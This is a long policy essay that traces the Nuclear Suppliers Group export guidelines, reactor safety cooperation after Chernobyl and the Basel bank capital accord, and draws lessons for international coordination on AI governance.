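Canada cut off nuclear exports to India and later demanded safeguards on all past and future Canadian aid before it would resume exports. The United States kept trading. Ribicoff called Canada the first supplier to accept a commercial disadvantage in order to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

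Kissinger wanted the suppliers to act together. He disliked the idea of the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", when the spread of nuclear weapons would threaten many other countries first. He chose a quiet meeting of the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries over a large public conference. He and his advisers also assumed that the Soviet Union should take part from the start. It had exported little nuclear technology, but it could export much more later, and it had co-sponsored the NPT with the United States.

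By December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to come. West Germany said it would come if all the key suppliers did, by which it meant France. Japan had not answered. This was an assurance game, since West Germany was willing to discuss restraint but not while France, its main competitor, stayed free to take its customers. France's decision would therefore probably settle West Germany's and Japan's as well.

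France disliked the spread of nuclear weapons too, but it did not want to look like a member of a "cartel" of nuclear haves. Kissinger won it over by promising in a letter that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and that its meetings would stay confidential. These concessions weakened the agreement. According to the National Security Archive, French officials remarked that the result would be the least common denominator, and the American negotiator George Vest replied that this was the nature of such activities.

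The seven governments met in London in April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, sent to Kissinger afterward by two members of the National Security Council staff, reports that the governments broadly agreed to require a promise not to use the goods sold for nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards on those goods, protection against theft, and the same conditions on any resale. They disagreed about enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Americans wanted such plants sold only to buyers that accepted safeguards on everything nuclear in their territory (full-scope safeguards). France refused because this would have amounted to imposing the NPT's obligations, and none of the others would agree to stricter conditions than France accepted.

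Canada pressed for full-scope safeguards again that September, and Washington didn't take a side because it wanted to keep France involved. The Soviet Union also wanted the stricter rule. It had fewer customers, so it presumably had less to lose.

### What the guidelines required

The seven agreed on their guidelines in November 1975, and in 1976 they admitted seven more countries from both sides of the Cold War. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In January 1978 fifteen governments sent the text to the IAEA, which published it with their cover letters as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The governments wrote in those letters that one aim was to take safeguards out of "the field of commercial competition".

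The main conditions for selling goods on the trigger list were these:

- The buyer's government promises not to use them for any nuclear explosive, even a supposedly peaceful one.
- IAEA safeguards cover them, with exceptions only after the supplier has consulted the others.
- The buyer protects them against theft to an agreed level.
- The buyer passes them on only if the next recipient makes the same promises. The most sensitive items also need the original supplier's consent.
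- Safeguards extend to copies of an imported enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant. For at least 20 years, any new plant of the same type in the buyer's country counts as a copy.
- An imported enrichment plant does not enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

Under the guidelines, suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing plants were asked only to "exercise restraint" and to encourage shared ownership. The United States had wanted the supplier to help run every such plant, but other members objected, and supplier participation became optional.

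The guidelines also said that suppliers would consult at once if a buyer cheated. During these talks, none would act in a way that could undermine measures the others might take. They could then agree to stop supplying the buyer. This addressed the problem Canada had faced in 1974, when it acted alone in punishing India.

The guidelines were not legally binding. Each government applied them through its own export licenses, and no inspector checked the suppliers. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote that they could not yet fully apply the rules on technology because they lacked the necessary laws. The guidelines were a common minimum standard, and Czechoslovakia and Poland chose to exceed it, writing that they would supply only countries with full-scope safeguards.

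### What became of the disputed sales

The guidelines did not cancel any of these contracts, because Kissinger had promised they would not apply to deals already signed. The United States dealt with the contracts separately.

South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defense, gave up its reprocessing plant in early 1976 under strong American pressure. Cleary compared American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan and found that the most important factor was usually how much a country valued its relationship with Washington.

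Pakistan would not give way. Washington asked France to help "deter or delay" the plant, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*. In December 1976 France announced that it would guarantee fuel to countries that bought its reactors, so that they would not need such plants, but this apparently did not affect the Pakistani contract, according to Papers Past's *French nuclear decision*. France withdrew in 1978. It refused to announce the cancellation publicly because it feared controversy at home, according to the History and Public Policy Program's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978). The Wilson Center's *Elysée Views on Reprocessing Issues* (1978) records that a member of the French president's staff told the American embassy that Pakistan was already looking for another supplier.

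West Germany kept its contract with Brazil, but the project faltered, mostly because of its own problems. Krugman, who urged Brazil to hold off on further contracts, reported that the estimated cost had risen from about $5 billion to between $25 billion and $30 billion. The CIA's *The Brazil-FRG Nuclear Accord* attributed the project's problems to rising prices, unproven technology and disputes over what West Germany had to share, and found that Brazil had radically scaled back the enrichment and reprocessing plants.

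The agreement's effect is easier to see in later sales. Resources' *Proliferation an old concern renewed* reports that France and West Germany each decided to stop or discourage exports of such plants. Neither appears to have signed another contract like those with Brazil and Pakistan after 1977. Each country announced its policy as its own decision, but by then each knew that its main competitor was doing much the same.

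### The stricter rule and its exceptions

After 1978 the group stopped meeting, mainly because France and West Germany still opposed full-scope safeguards. It met again only after the Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how far Iraq had come toward a bomb. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had let the IAEA inspect its declared sites, but it had secretly built others using imported "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

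In 1992 the members agreed to sell trigger-list goods only to countries with full-scope safeguards, and they adopted separate controls on dual-use goods. Canada and the Soviet Union had wanted the safeguards rule 17 years earlier, and France and Germany had already adopted it for themselves by 1992. The rule exempted existing contracts and, in exceptional cases, supplies essential to a reactor's safety. Russia relied on the safety exemption in 2001 to send fuel to India, though most other members objected.

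The group made its largest exception in September 2008, for India. India had never joined the NPT and kept part of its nuclear program for weapons, so the 1992 rule barred it from most nuclear trade. The United States wanted India as a partner and asked the group, which by then had 45 members, to exempt it. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted almost to the end, then gave way under American pressure. In return for the exemption, India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, accept safeguards on the civilian ones and continue its voluntary halt to testing. India could now buy reactors from the suppliers while keeping its weapons, even though its own nuclear explosion had led them to form the group. France signed a nuclear agreement with India that same month.

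China joined the group in 2004. It was building reactors for Pakistan, which also lacked full-scope safeguards, and could continue under contracts that predated its membership. In 2010 it confirmed plans for two more reactors at Chashma and argued that an earlier agreement covered them. The United States disagreed, but the group had no means of stopping the sale, and China has since supplied larger reactors near Karachi. The IAEA inspects all of these reactors, so the sales meet the minimum standard of the 1978 guidelines but not the newer requirement for full-scope safeguards. China probably wanted to support both an ally and its own reactor industry, and the exemption for India made its conduct harder to criticize.

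### Why it held as far as it did

Seven governments could settle the first guidelines because almost nobody else could sell a complete reactor or fuel plant. A supplier could hardly sell a reprocessing plant in secret, because such a plant takes years to build and serves few purposes. This made up for the lack of inspectors, since any supplier that broke the agreement would expect the others to find out. Some proposals for AI would track advanced chips for a similar reason.

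The suppliers also shared a fear of nuclear proliferation. American officials expected that more nuclear-armed countries would make war and general instability more likely, and they judged that France would not want others to erode its status as a nuclear power. The Soviet Union had the same interest. All three had reason to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, both to protect their status and to avoid war, which may be why the Cold War did so little to hinder their cooperation.

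American pressure mattered most in the individual cases. The United States supplied France with highly enriched uranium and gave South Korea military protection. But its influence depended partly on its nuclear sales. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Domestic Council and National Security Council Staffs* warned that as the United States lost orders to other suppliers, it also lost the leverage to obtain strict safeguards. A country that stops selling to set an example may therefore find it harder to persuade others to follow.

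Weak demand also helped the agreement hold. Reactor orders fell sharply in the late 1970s, and Brazil's troubles showed that the fuel plants were a poor investment. The suppliers gave up less business than they had expected, so the agreement was never fully tested against the commercial pressure that had produced it.

Ribicoff had expected this pressure to defeat any voluntary restraint. He argued that France and West Germany would not give up the sweetener they offered buyers while the United States kept offering cheap fuel. They would also suspect that American proposals were meant to protect American sales. So he wanted the suppliers to divide the reactor market, with the United States accepting a smaller share. Governments did not adopt the plan, but the agreement survived.

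### The charge of a cartel, and the buyers who went around it

Many buyers saw the guidelines as the work of a sellers' cartel. The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology without discrimination, and Iran, a member, regarded any refusal as a breach of that promise. The suppliers had drawn up the guidelines in secret and without the buyers, and published them in 1978 partly to answer this complaint.

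The charge that the suppliers acted as a cartel is not very convincing in commercial terms, since they did not fix prices or divide up customers, and they kept competing for reactor orders. It is stronger as a political charge, because countries that already had fuel plants were deciding who else could have them. The exemption for India strengthened the political charge. Other countries had accepted full-scope safeguards in order to trade, while India got most of the same trade and kept its weapons program.

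Determined buyers also found ways around the suppliers. Vest told Kissinger in January 1976 that the guidelines would not stop a country from developing the technology itself. Brazil built its own enrichment plant in secret. It gave up its early work on weapons for other reasons, including a long effort to cooperate with its rival Argentina. By 1995, according to Dunlap, both countries had accepted full safeguards.

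Pakistan switched from plutonium to enriched uranium. The engineer A. Q. Khan had returned from a job in the Netherlands with designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. His agents bought the parts separately from Western companies. In 1978 British officials discovered an order for inverters, which control a motor's speed. Inverters have many ordinary uses and were not on the trigger list. Nonproarchive's *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023) shows that Britain then planned general controls on inverters suitable for centrifuges. But other parts had already reached Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

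In 2004 Khan admitted selling nuclear secrets to Iran, Libya and North Korea, though Dawn reports that he later retracted the admission. The suppliers had made it much harder to buy a whole plant from a government, but they had much less control over a buyer who could assemble one from parts and then become a supplier himself.

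## Reactor safety after Chernobyl, and how far AI resembles nuclear power

The export guidelines aimed to stop buyers from using civilian nuclear plants to make bombs. They did nothing to prevent accidents, and until 1986 each country decided more or less alone how safe its reactors had to be. On April 26 of that year a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and its fallout reached much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident two days later, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation.

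### Warnings between states and visits between operators

States dealt with the secrecy first. By September 26 they had adopted a treaty that requires a government to report the time, place and nature of any accident whose radiation may endanger another country. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* explains that the government must tell the IAEA and must warn the affected states directly or through it. The treaty took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. A promise to warn neighbors demands little of governments and does not require anyone to run a safer reactor, which may be why states agreed on it within five months. The incident channel between the United States and China is the same kind of promise.

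In a separate effort, the companies and state enterprises that run reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in May 1989. WANO writes in its own history that Chernobyl had made it clear "that an event at one plant impacted every plant". Teams from other operators visit each member's reactors about every four years and tell the managers what they found. WANO now also collects around 60 indicators from every reactor each quarter, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. Membership is voluntary, but every commercial operator belongs. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, Peter Prozesky, who ran WANO at the time, credited much of its success to peer pressure and collective responsibility.

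WANO's *Safety is everyone's business* says that the founders put aside their competitive differences. Those differences were probably small to begin with. French and Japanese plants can't take each other's customers because their grids aren't connected, so their engineers could share what they knew without losing business.

WANO copied the institute that American operators had set up after Three Mile Island, which is also the model for the proposal that AI companies should police one another. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, the American institute has tighter sanctions than WANO because all its members work under one country's laws and regulator. AI companies in one country might be able to adopt similar sanctions, but a worldwide group of AI companies would more likely resemble WANO.

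### The Convention on Nuclear Safety, step by step

Governments took longer to agree on the safety of the reactors themselves. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each party to have safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator that is effectively separate from anyone promoting nuclear energy. The parties must also assess each plant's safety throughout its life, prepare for emergencies and design reactors with several layers of protection. The preamble describes these as fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards", so the convention doesn't specify how thick a wall must be or how large an earthquake a plant must survive.

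The parties check on one another in a three-year cycle, which the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) sets out:

1. About 19 months before a review meeting, the parties elect officers and divide into country groups, which mix large nuclear programs with small ones and with countries that have none.
2. At least seven and a half months before the meeting, each party submits a national report on how it has carried out its obligations.
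3. The other parties read the report and have until four months before the meeting to send written questions and comments.
4. The country under review must answer at least a month before the meeting.
5. At the meeting, in Vienna, it presents its report to its group and answers further questions. The group then agrees on a review that lists good practices, challenges and suggestions.
6. All the parties adopt a public summary of the meeting by consensus. In its next report, each country describes what it has done about its challenges.

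The reviewers work from what a country chooses to report, and no inspector visits a plant during this process. The reviewers' debates are confidential. A country that ignores the principles faces no sanction, and if two countries disagree about what the convention requires, it offers them only consultation at a meeting.

The negotiators kept the treaty mild because they considered each country responsible for regulating its own reactors, and because they wanted the countries with the most dangerous reactors to join. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, followed the negotiations. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993) describes the draft as "incentive-oriented" and designed to win wide support, especially from countries whose Soviet-designed reactors lacked basic safety features. Strict technical rules would have put those countries in breach immediately,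 and they could have stayed out. Confidential debates served a similar purpose, since officials are more willing to admit a fault if the press won't report it.

### Evidence that the reviews improve safety

GAO doubted the method at first. Its later report *Nuclear Safety* said it was unclear how peer pressure would bring about change, because the countries would be assessing themselves.

The fullest evidence comes from a survey in GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010). Of the 64 parties that GAO approached, 32 completed it, and nearly all considered the convention useful for strengthening safety at home and worldwide. The respondents were governments judging their own treaty, and GAO had promised not to identify them. GAO's interviews produced more specific claims. Officials from China and Pakistan said the convention had helped lead their countries to make their nuclear regulators more independent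 and effective. The United States agreed to discuss stricter limits on radiation exposure with state governments and plant owners after other countries questioned its 2008 report.

Nobody can say how much safer the convention made reactors. Half of the countries in the survey complained that national reports contained no performance measures, which would have shown whether a country was improving. It is also hard to separate the convention's effect from that of aid. The United States and 20 other countries and organizations gave $1.9 billion to improve the safety of Soviet-designed reactors, so some of the countries that reported progress had also received equipment and training.

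Japan is the best-documented failure. At the 2008 review meeting, other countries criticized it for being slow to reform a reporting system in which falsified inspection data had been found, and urged it to review how well its reactors would withstand earthquakes. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* reported this from documents released under a freedom of information request. Three years later, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and about 160,000 people had to leave their homes. Better protection against earthquakes might not have kept out the tsunami. But Japan's nuclear regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, 15 years after the convention began requiring an effective separation. The plant's operator also belonged to WANO. Japan's critics could use both kinds of peer review,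 but neither let them compel a change.

Participation has since become patchier as membership has grown. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), 87 of the 98 parties attended the April 2026 meeting, 13 had submitted no national report and 33 had asked no written questions. None of the 13 operates a power reactor, so the gaps matter less. The countries with reactors seem to take the exercise seriously. The parties exchanged 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered. France alone received more than 240, according to its regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

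At the same meeting Ukraine reported that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of its Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces occupy, in the war. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said the occupation prevents Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant effectively. Russia is also a party to the convention, and the other parties could do little at the meeting except argue over the wording of the summary.

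### The Swiss proposal after Fukushima

Switzerland tried to turn one of the convention's principles into a firm requirement. In December 2013 it proposed an amendment requiring countries to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The same objectives would "also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out suitable improvements. Improving existing plants was the expensive part, because more than half of the world's reactors were at least 30 years old.

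In April 2014 the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to hold a conference on the amendment. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them with the vote. By October, diplomats were telling Bloomberg that the United States and Russia were working together to block the plan, although relations between them had collapsed over Ukraine.

The diplomats described cost as the main motive. France was spending about $13 billion on extra protection for 59 reactors, including bunkers for backup power, while American companies planned to spend about $3 billion on portable generators and cooling equipment for around 100. This was roughly $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States, though some estimates put French spending per reactor closer to four or five times the American figure. American plants were already struggling against cheap natural gas. A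 European standard would also have made the United States seem to take safety less seriously, which could hurt its nuclear industry. Russia exported more reactors than any other country. China and India gave the amendment some support, and they were mostly building new plants, where the extra protection costs less.

Opponents also argued that national parliaments would need years to ratify an amendment, according to diplomats cited in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). Some thought a stricter convention would deter countries that were already reluctant to take full part in the reviews. Both concerns are reasonable, and the negotiators of the early 1990s shared the second. But Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, said the resistance was mainly political and that many countries feared the cost of upgrading old plants.

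The parties agreed to proceed by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto. The convention would have allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt the amendment if consensus failed, but an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so the United States and Russia could still have ignored the new rule. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the conference, warned against a "two tiered, two speed" system. In February 2015 the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

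The declaration, printed in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), keeps much of what Switzerland wanted for new plants. For existing plants it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". None of it is legally binding. The principles guide the parties "as appropriate", and countries describe in their national reports how they follow them. In 2026 the parties, assessing their own compliance, recorded that these reports confirmed continued alignment with the principles.

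Russia's delegate was pleased that the conference had preserved the convention's "integrity" (Berdennikov, 2015, *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation*). Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Wanner as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". But *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, an announcement by his own agency, ENSI, quotes him calling the result a success for nuclear safety and for Switzerland.

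No country lowered its standard, so this wasn't leveling-down. The European Union had made similar requirements binding on its members in July 2014. It could act alone because stricter rules in France don't cause French power plants to lose customers to American ones. The amendment failed because a common minimum standard costs the most for the countries furthest below it, and two of those countries were too important to leave out.

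### Closing reactors to join the European Union

The European Union had much more success when it could offer membership and money. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia wanted to join, and they were running eight old Soviet-designed reactors that Western governments considered too unsafe to upgrade. Two of them, at Ignalina in Lithuania, were of the same basic type as Chernobyl. The other six, at Kozloduy in Bulgaria and Bohunice in Slovakia, were early pressurized-water reactors. The European Parliament's *Nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia 2014-2020* describes the bargain. The three countries promised to close all eight reactors before the end of their planned lives, and the EU promised to help pay for dismantling them.

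OSW's *Decommissioning of nuclear power plants a growing problem for the EU* (2012) reports that the EU's auditors found all eight reactors had closed as agreed. The closures took place between 2002 and 2009 and were unpopular. BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* reported at the time that Bulgaria accepted 2006 as the closing date for two of its reactors only on a condition. Lithuania got most of its electricity from the Ignalina plant. In a 2008 referendum, nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep the plant running for longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count, and the last reactor shut down at the end of 2009.

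All three countries also belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which already covered such reactors. Under Article 6, a country that can't upgrade an unsafe plant should plan to close it "as soon as practically possible", but may take its energy needs and the economic impact into account. A government could read this as permission to wait, whereas the accession treaties named the reactors to be closed and the years. Russia was bound by the same article but wasn't applying to join the EU, and it went on running Chernobyl-type reactors for decades.

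The EU also gave the three countries €2.85 billion between 1999 and 2013, in recognition of what the European Parliament called the exceptional burden of their commitments. The money was less effective than the condition for membership. Dismantling ran late and over budget, and the European Court of Auditors (2016) concluded that the funding had not created the right incentives to finish on time. By then the three countries were members, so the EU could no longer refuse to admit them. It is also harder to judge progress in dismantling a reactor than to see whether one is running.

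In AI, this kind of bargain needs a group that controls something outsiders badly want, such as a market, advanced chips or access to the best models. It works best on countries weaker than the group. The United States and China are the countries that most need to restrain themselves, but neither is desperate to join any existing group.

### Calls for an "IAEA for AI"

The best-known proposal to copy the nuclear system came from OpenAI. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* reported that on May 22, 2023, Sam Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, named the IAEA as a model for regulating superintelligence. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quoted their post, which said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA". They proposed placing any project above a certain level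 of capability or computing power under an international authority that could inspect it.

Later versions of the proposal put less weight on inspection. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Altman said the world might need such a body to coordinate internationally, and especially to respond quickly when circumstances change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that in May OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in July Altman proposed a US-led forum modelled on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA, and that he thought it could guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

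In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall call for an international AI agency and want governments to begin building it through the United Nations. They argue that AI is too important for a few companies or powerful states to decide its direction. A forum led by Washington would be quicker to set up, but it would leave out most of the countries that an accident could harm.

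"An IAEA for AI" is ambiguous because the IAEA does two very different jobs. It carries out safeguards inspections, which states have accepted by treaty. It also works on reactor safety, where it publishes standards, runs meetings and sends experts to countries that invite them, but can't order anyone to shut down a dangerous plant. OpenAI's 2023 proposal combined the two by calling for an inspectorate that would test whether AI projects met safety standards, a power states have never given the IAEA over reactors.

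### Where AI differs from nuclear power

A power reactor stays in one place for decades, but once a thief copies a trained model or its developer publishes it, nobody can recall every copy. The computer chips used to train the largest models are easier to track, because a developer needs many thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. But counting chips shows only that someone could be training a powerful model, not how carefully they are doing it. Reactor safety is also hard to judge from outside, because a plant with bad procedures looks like any other. WANO dealt with this by sending people into plants. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are more like those people than like the IAEA's inspectors, who use seals and cameras.

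A safety framework would have fewer parties to coordinate in AI than in nuclear power. By April 2026, 37 members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety had nuclear plants running, under construction or permanently shut, and WANO has more than 125 members. Only a small number of companies are at the frontier of AI, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so two governments could cover most of the danger. This may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. In a few years, a company that is well behind today may be able to build something as dangerous as what the leaders have now.

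States own many reactors, and private operators need a license that the regulator can revoke. Frontier AI models belong to private companies that compete for the same customers worldwide, and few governments license the training of models. Most governments would therefore need new domestic laws before they could keep an international commitment. Competition also makes peer review harder. An engineer visiting a rival AI company might learn how to build its next product, while one visiting another company's reactor learns little that could be used to take its business. AI companies have used independent evaluators partly for this reason, but even those evaluators have had to negotiate over trade secrets.

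The nuclear calendar would be far too slow for AI. Parties to the convention are supposed to meet at least every three years, but the pandemic canceled one meeting and they held no review between 2017 and 2023. In that time AI researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and released GPT-4. After the Fukushima accident, it took almost four years to reach the Vienna Declaration. Even reactors now change faster than the convention. It covers only land-based power plants, and in 2026 France, Japan and Canada suggested discussing which newer types of reactor should count. Outdated rules could be a more serious problem for AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) think their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient today, but they admit that advances in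 AI or changes in how developers build it could weaken the treaty.

Nuclear engineers also had a shared idea of what a safe plant was. The convention's duties are based largely on principles that the IAEA had published in 1993, and radiation has agreed units and dose limits. Researchers have no comparable measure of whether an AI model will follow its instructions or help someone make a weapon. Countries could still exchange reports on their AI regulation, much as they do for reactors, without agreeing on what a safe model is, but to set a common minimum standard they would have to agree on how safe a model must be.

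An accident abroad hurts a careful nuclear operator even when no radiation reaches it. After Fukushima, every reactor in Japan shut down, including those the tsunami had not touched, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power. Operators therefore have a selfish reason to help the worst among them improve. AI companies' fates are less clearly linked, since California's November 2026 lawsuit over AI incidents named only OpenAI, and a careful competitor might even gain customers when a rival is disgraced. A large enough AI disaster would presumably hurt careful companies too, either directly or by turning the public against the whole industry. Reactor operators learned from real accidents that they shared this risk, and founded their two associations only after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

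### Whether the comparison is about incentives

People who compare AI with nuclear power can accept most of these differences and still defend the comparison, because they claim only that rivals in both fields are afraid to be careful alone, not that a model is like a reactor. The Soviet Union and the United States cooperated on the IAEA while they continued to build up their arsenals. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, Altman argues that rival powers have already found ways to govern dangerous technologies together.

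This is a good answer to the objection that AI is too unlike uranium for the history to be relevant. One of its two weaknesses is that physics partly determines the incentives. A secret training run is probably easier to hide than a secret reactor, and a government that doubts it could catch others cheating has less reason to hold back.

The comparison's other weakness is that reactor operators hardly competed with each other, so they could cooperate after Chernobyl without settling who would lose business. Their problem was easier than the one AI companies face, yet their governments still refused a binding design rule once it threatened to cost billions. The sellers of reactors and fuel plants in the 1970s were competing for the same buyers and still agreed on conditions of sale. Their guidelines are therefore a better precedent for an argument from incentives than the reactor conventions.

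## Bank capital and ship safety: agreements against commercial undercutting

Banks and shipowners compete across borders, unlike the operators of nuclear reactors. In the 1980s a bank in Tokyo could win a borrower from a bank in New York, and a ship registered in Liberia could win cargo from one registered in France. In both industries, lighter rules at home lowered a company's costs. Bank regulators responded with a common minimum standard that each enforces on its own banks. European ports began inspecting foreign ships and holding the dangerous ones until their owners repaired them.

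### Why a bank with less capital can lend more cheaply

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses first, so a bank with $8 of capital behind $100 of loans can lose $8 before its depositors lose anything. Shareholders want a higher return than depositors because they carry this risk.

Suppose shareholders expect 12% a year and depositors 4%. A bank that funds a $100 loan with $8 of capital and $92 of deposits pays

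8 × 12% + 92 × 4% = $4.64 a year.

A rival with only $4 of capital pays

4 × 12% + 96 × 4% = $4.32 a year.

The rival can therefore charge 0.32 percentage points less and still satisfy its shareholders. On a $100 million loan, that saves the borrower $320,000 a year, enough to win over a large company.

The real difference is probably smaller, since shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return. But depositors don't demand much higher interest from the riskier bank, because governments insure deposits and tend to rescue large banks. Oatley points out in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that this safety net also encourages banks to make risky loans, since society pays if the borrowers default. So taxpayers bear part of the safety cost that the rival avoids.

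### From the US-British accord to the 8% rule

By the early 1980s the nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140% of their capital, and all three became unable to pay. Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund another $8.4 billion to deal with the crisis, but in return it wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones. According to Oatley, Congress then made the higher requirements depend on an international agreement.

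The obvious place to negotiate an agreement was the Basel Committee, where bank regulators from the main industrial countries met in Switzerland, but it had made little progress. Tamura's doctoral thesis, *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (2005), based partly on interviews with officials and bankers, recounts how frustrated American regulators turned to the Bank of England instead. Banks in London faced the same Japanese competition, and the Bank of England also disliked the standard that was emerging in the European Community.

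British and American regulators announced a common measure of bank capital on January 8, 1987. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) justified common rules on both "prudential and competitive grounds". The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) gave its main purpose as bringing together the rules of all countries with major banking centers. The British government told Parliament that talks with European and Japanese supervisors were under way (Hansard, *International Banking Supervision*).

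Japan had seven of the world's ten largest banks, and Japanese banks did more than a third of international lending. The banks complained that the proposal was meant to slow their growth. But they feared that if Japan refused, they would be shut out of New York and London, which Tamura says would have been a disaster for their foreign business. So Japan negotiated over what would count as capital.

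Japanese banks owned shares in other companies that had risen greatly in value, and they wanted to count 70% of these unrealized gains as capital. American and British regulators objected because share prices could fall again, and German regulators objected too. Japanese officials replied that, by their calculation, the US-British formula made Japan's banks look much weaker than American ones, even though the rating agency Moody's gave nine of the Japanese banks its highest grade and had downgraded many of the large American banks. In September 1987 the United States, Britain and Japan settled on 45%, which allowed for the tax the banks would pay if they sold the shares. The Basel Committee adopted the full agreement, the Basel Accord, in July 1988.

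The Accord requires internationally active banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. It counts a loan to an ordinary company in full, a mortgage at 50%, a loan to a bank in a rich country at 20%, and a loan to a rich country's government at zero. A $100 company loan therefore needs $8 of capital and a $100 mortgage needs $4. Peter Cooke, who chaired the committee, said the committee had set the 8% figure "by the seat of the pants". It was close to what relatively strong banks already held.

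The Accord was not a treaty. Each country wrote the standard into its own rules and supervised its own banks, and about 100 countries eventually adopted it.

### A shared interest or a cost for Japan

Scholars disagree about why the agreement came about. In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (1989), the political scientist Ethan Kapstein argued that regulators coordinated because a common rule let them all make their banks safer without those banks losing business. In his view, every bank regulator faces a dilemma, because requiring more capital makes the banking system more stable but makes it harder for the country's banks to compete if they alone must hold it. New financial products had also made national rules less effective.

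Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, deny that the bank capital agreement produced joint gains. They argue that American politicians wanted to regulate their banks without a fight over lost business, and proposed international rules to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Japan agreed only after the United States used the importance of its financial market to make the old arrangement impossible to keep.

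The history of Congress's demands supports Oatley and Nabors's account of the American motive. The Accord's stated aims are consistent with both accounts. They included stability and "diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks", as quoted in a critical study by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Japan's conduct fits their account less well. Tamura found that the Japanese finance ministry wanted banks to hold more capital, but its own 1986 guidelines had failed to make them do so. The ministry used the foreign negotiations as leverage, leaking selected information to persuade the banks that the final terms might be severe. The banks were broadly satisfied with the result, because share prices were booming and they expected to reach 8% easily. One bank planned to use its capital ratio in its marketing.

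Both accounts can therefore be partly true. American worries about competition may have started the process, and a wider interest in stability may have made the result acceptable. Japan's banks were gaining ground on American ones, so Japan had reason to suspect American motives, and it needed a concession before it would sign. A Chinese state newspaper has made a similar accusation about the motives behind Amodei's plan to slow AI.

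### What the rule did to banks

*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed more than 130 papers for the Basel Committee. Major banks in the Group of Ten, the rich countries behind the Accord, raised their average capital ratio from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The largest increases were in countries whose banks started near or below 8%. This pattern is consistent with the Accord having worked, but investors were also demanding stronger banks at the time, and a published common ratio made weak banks easier to spot.

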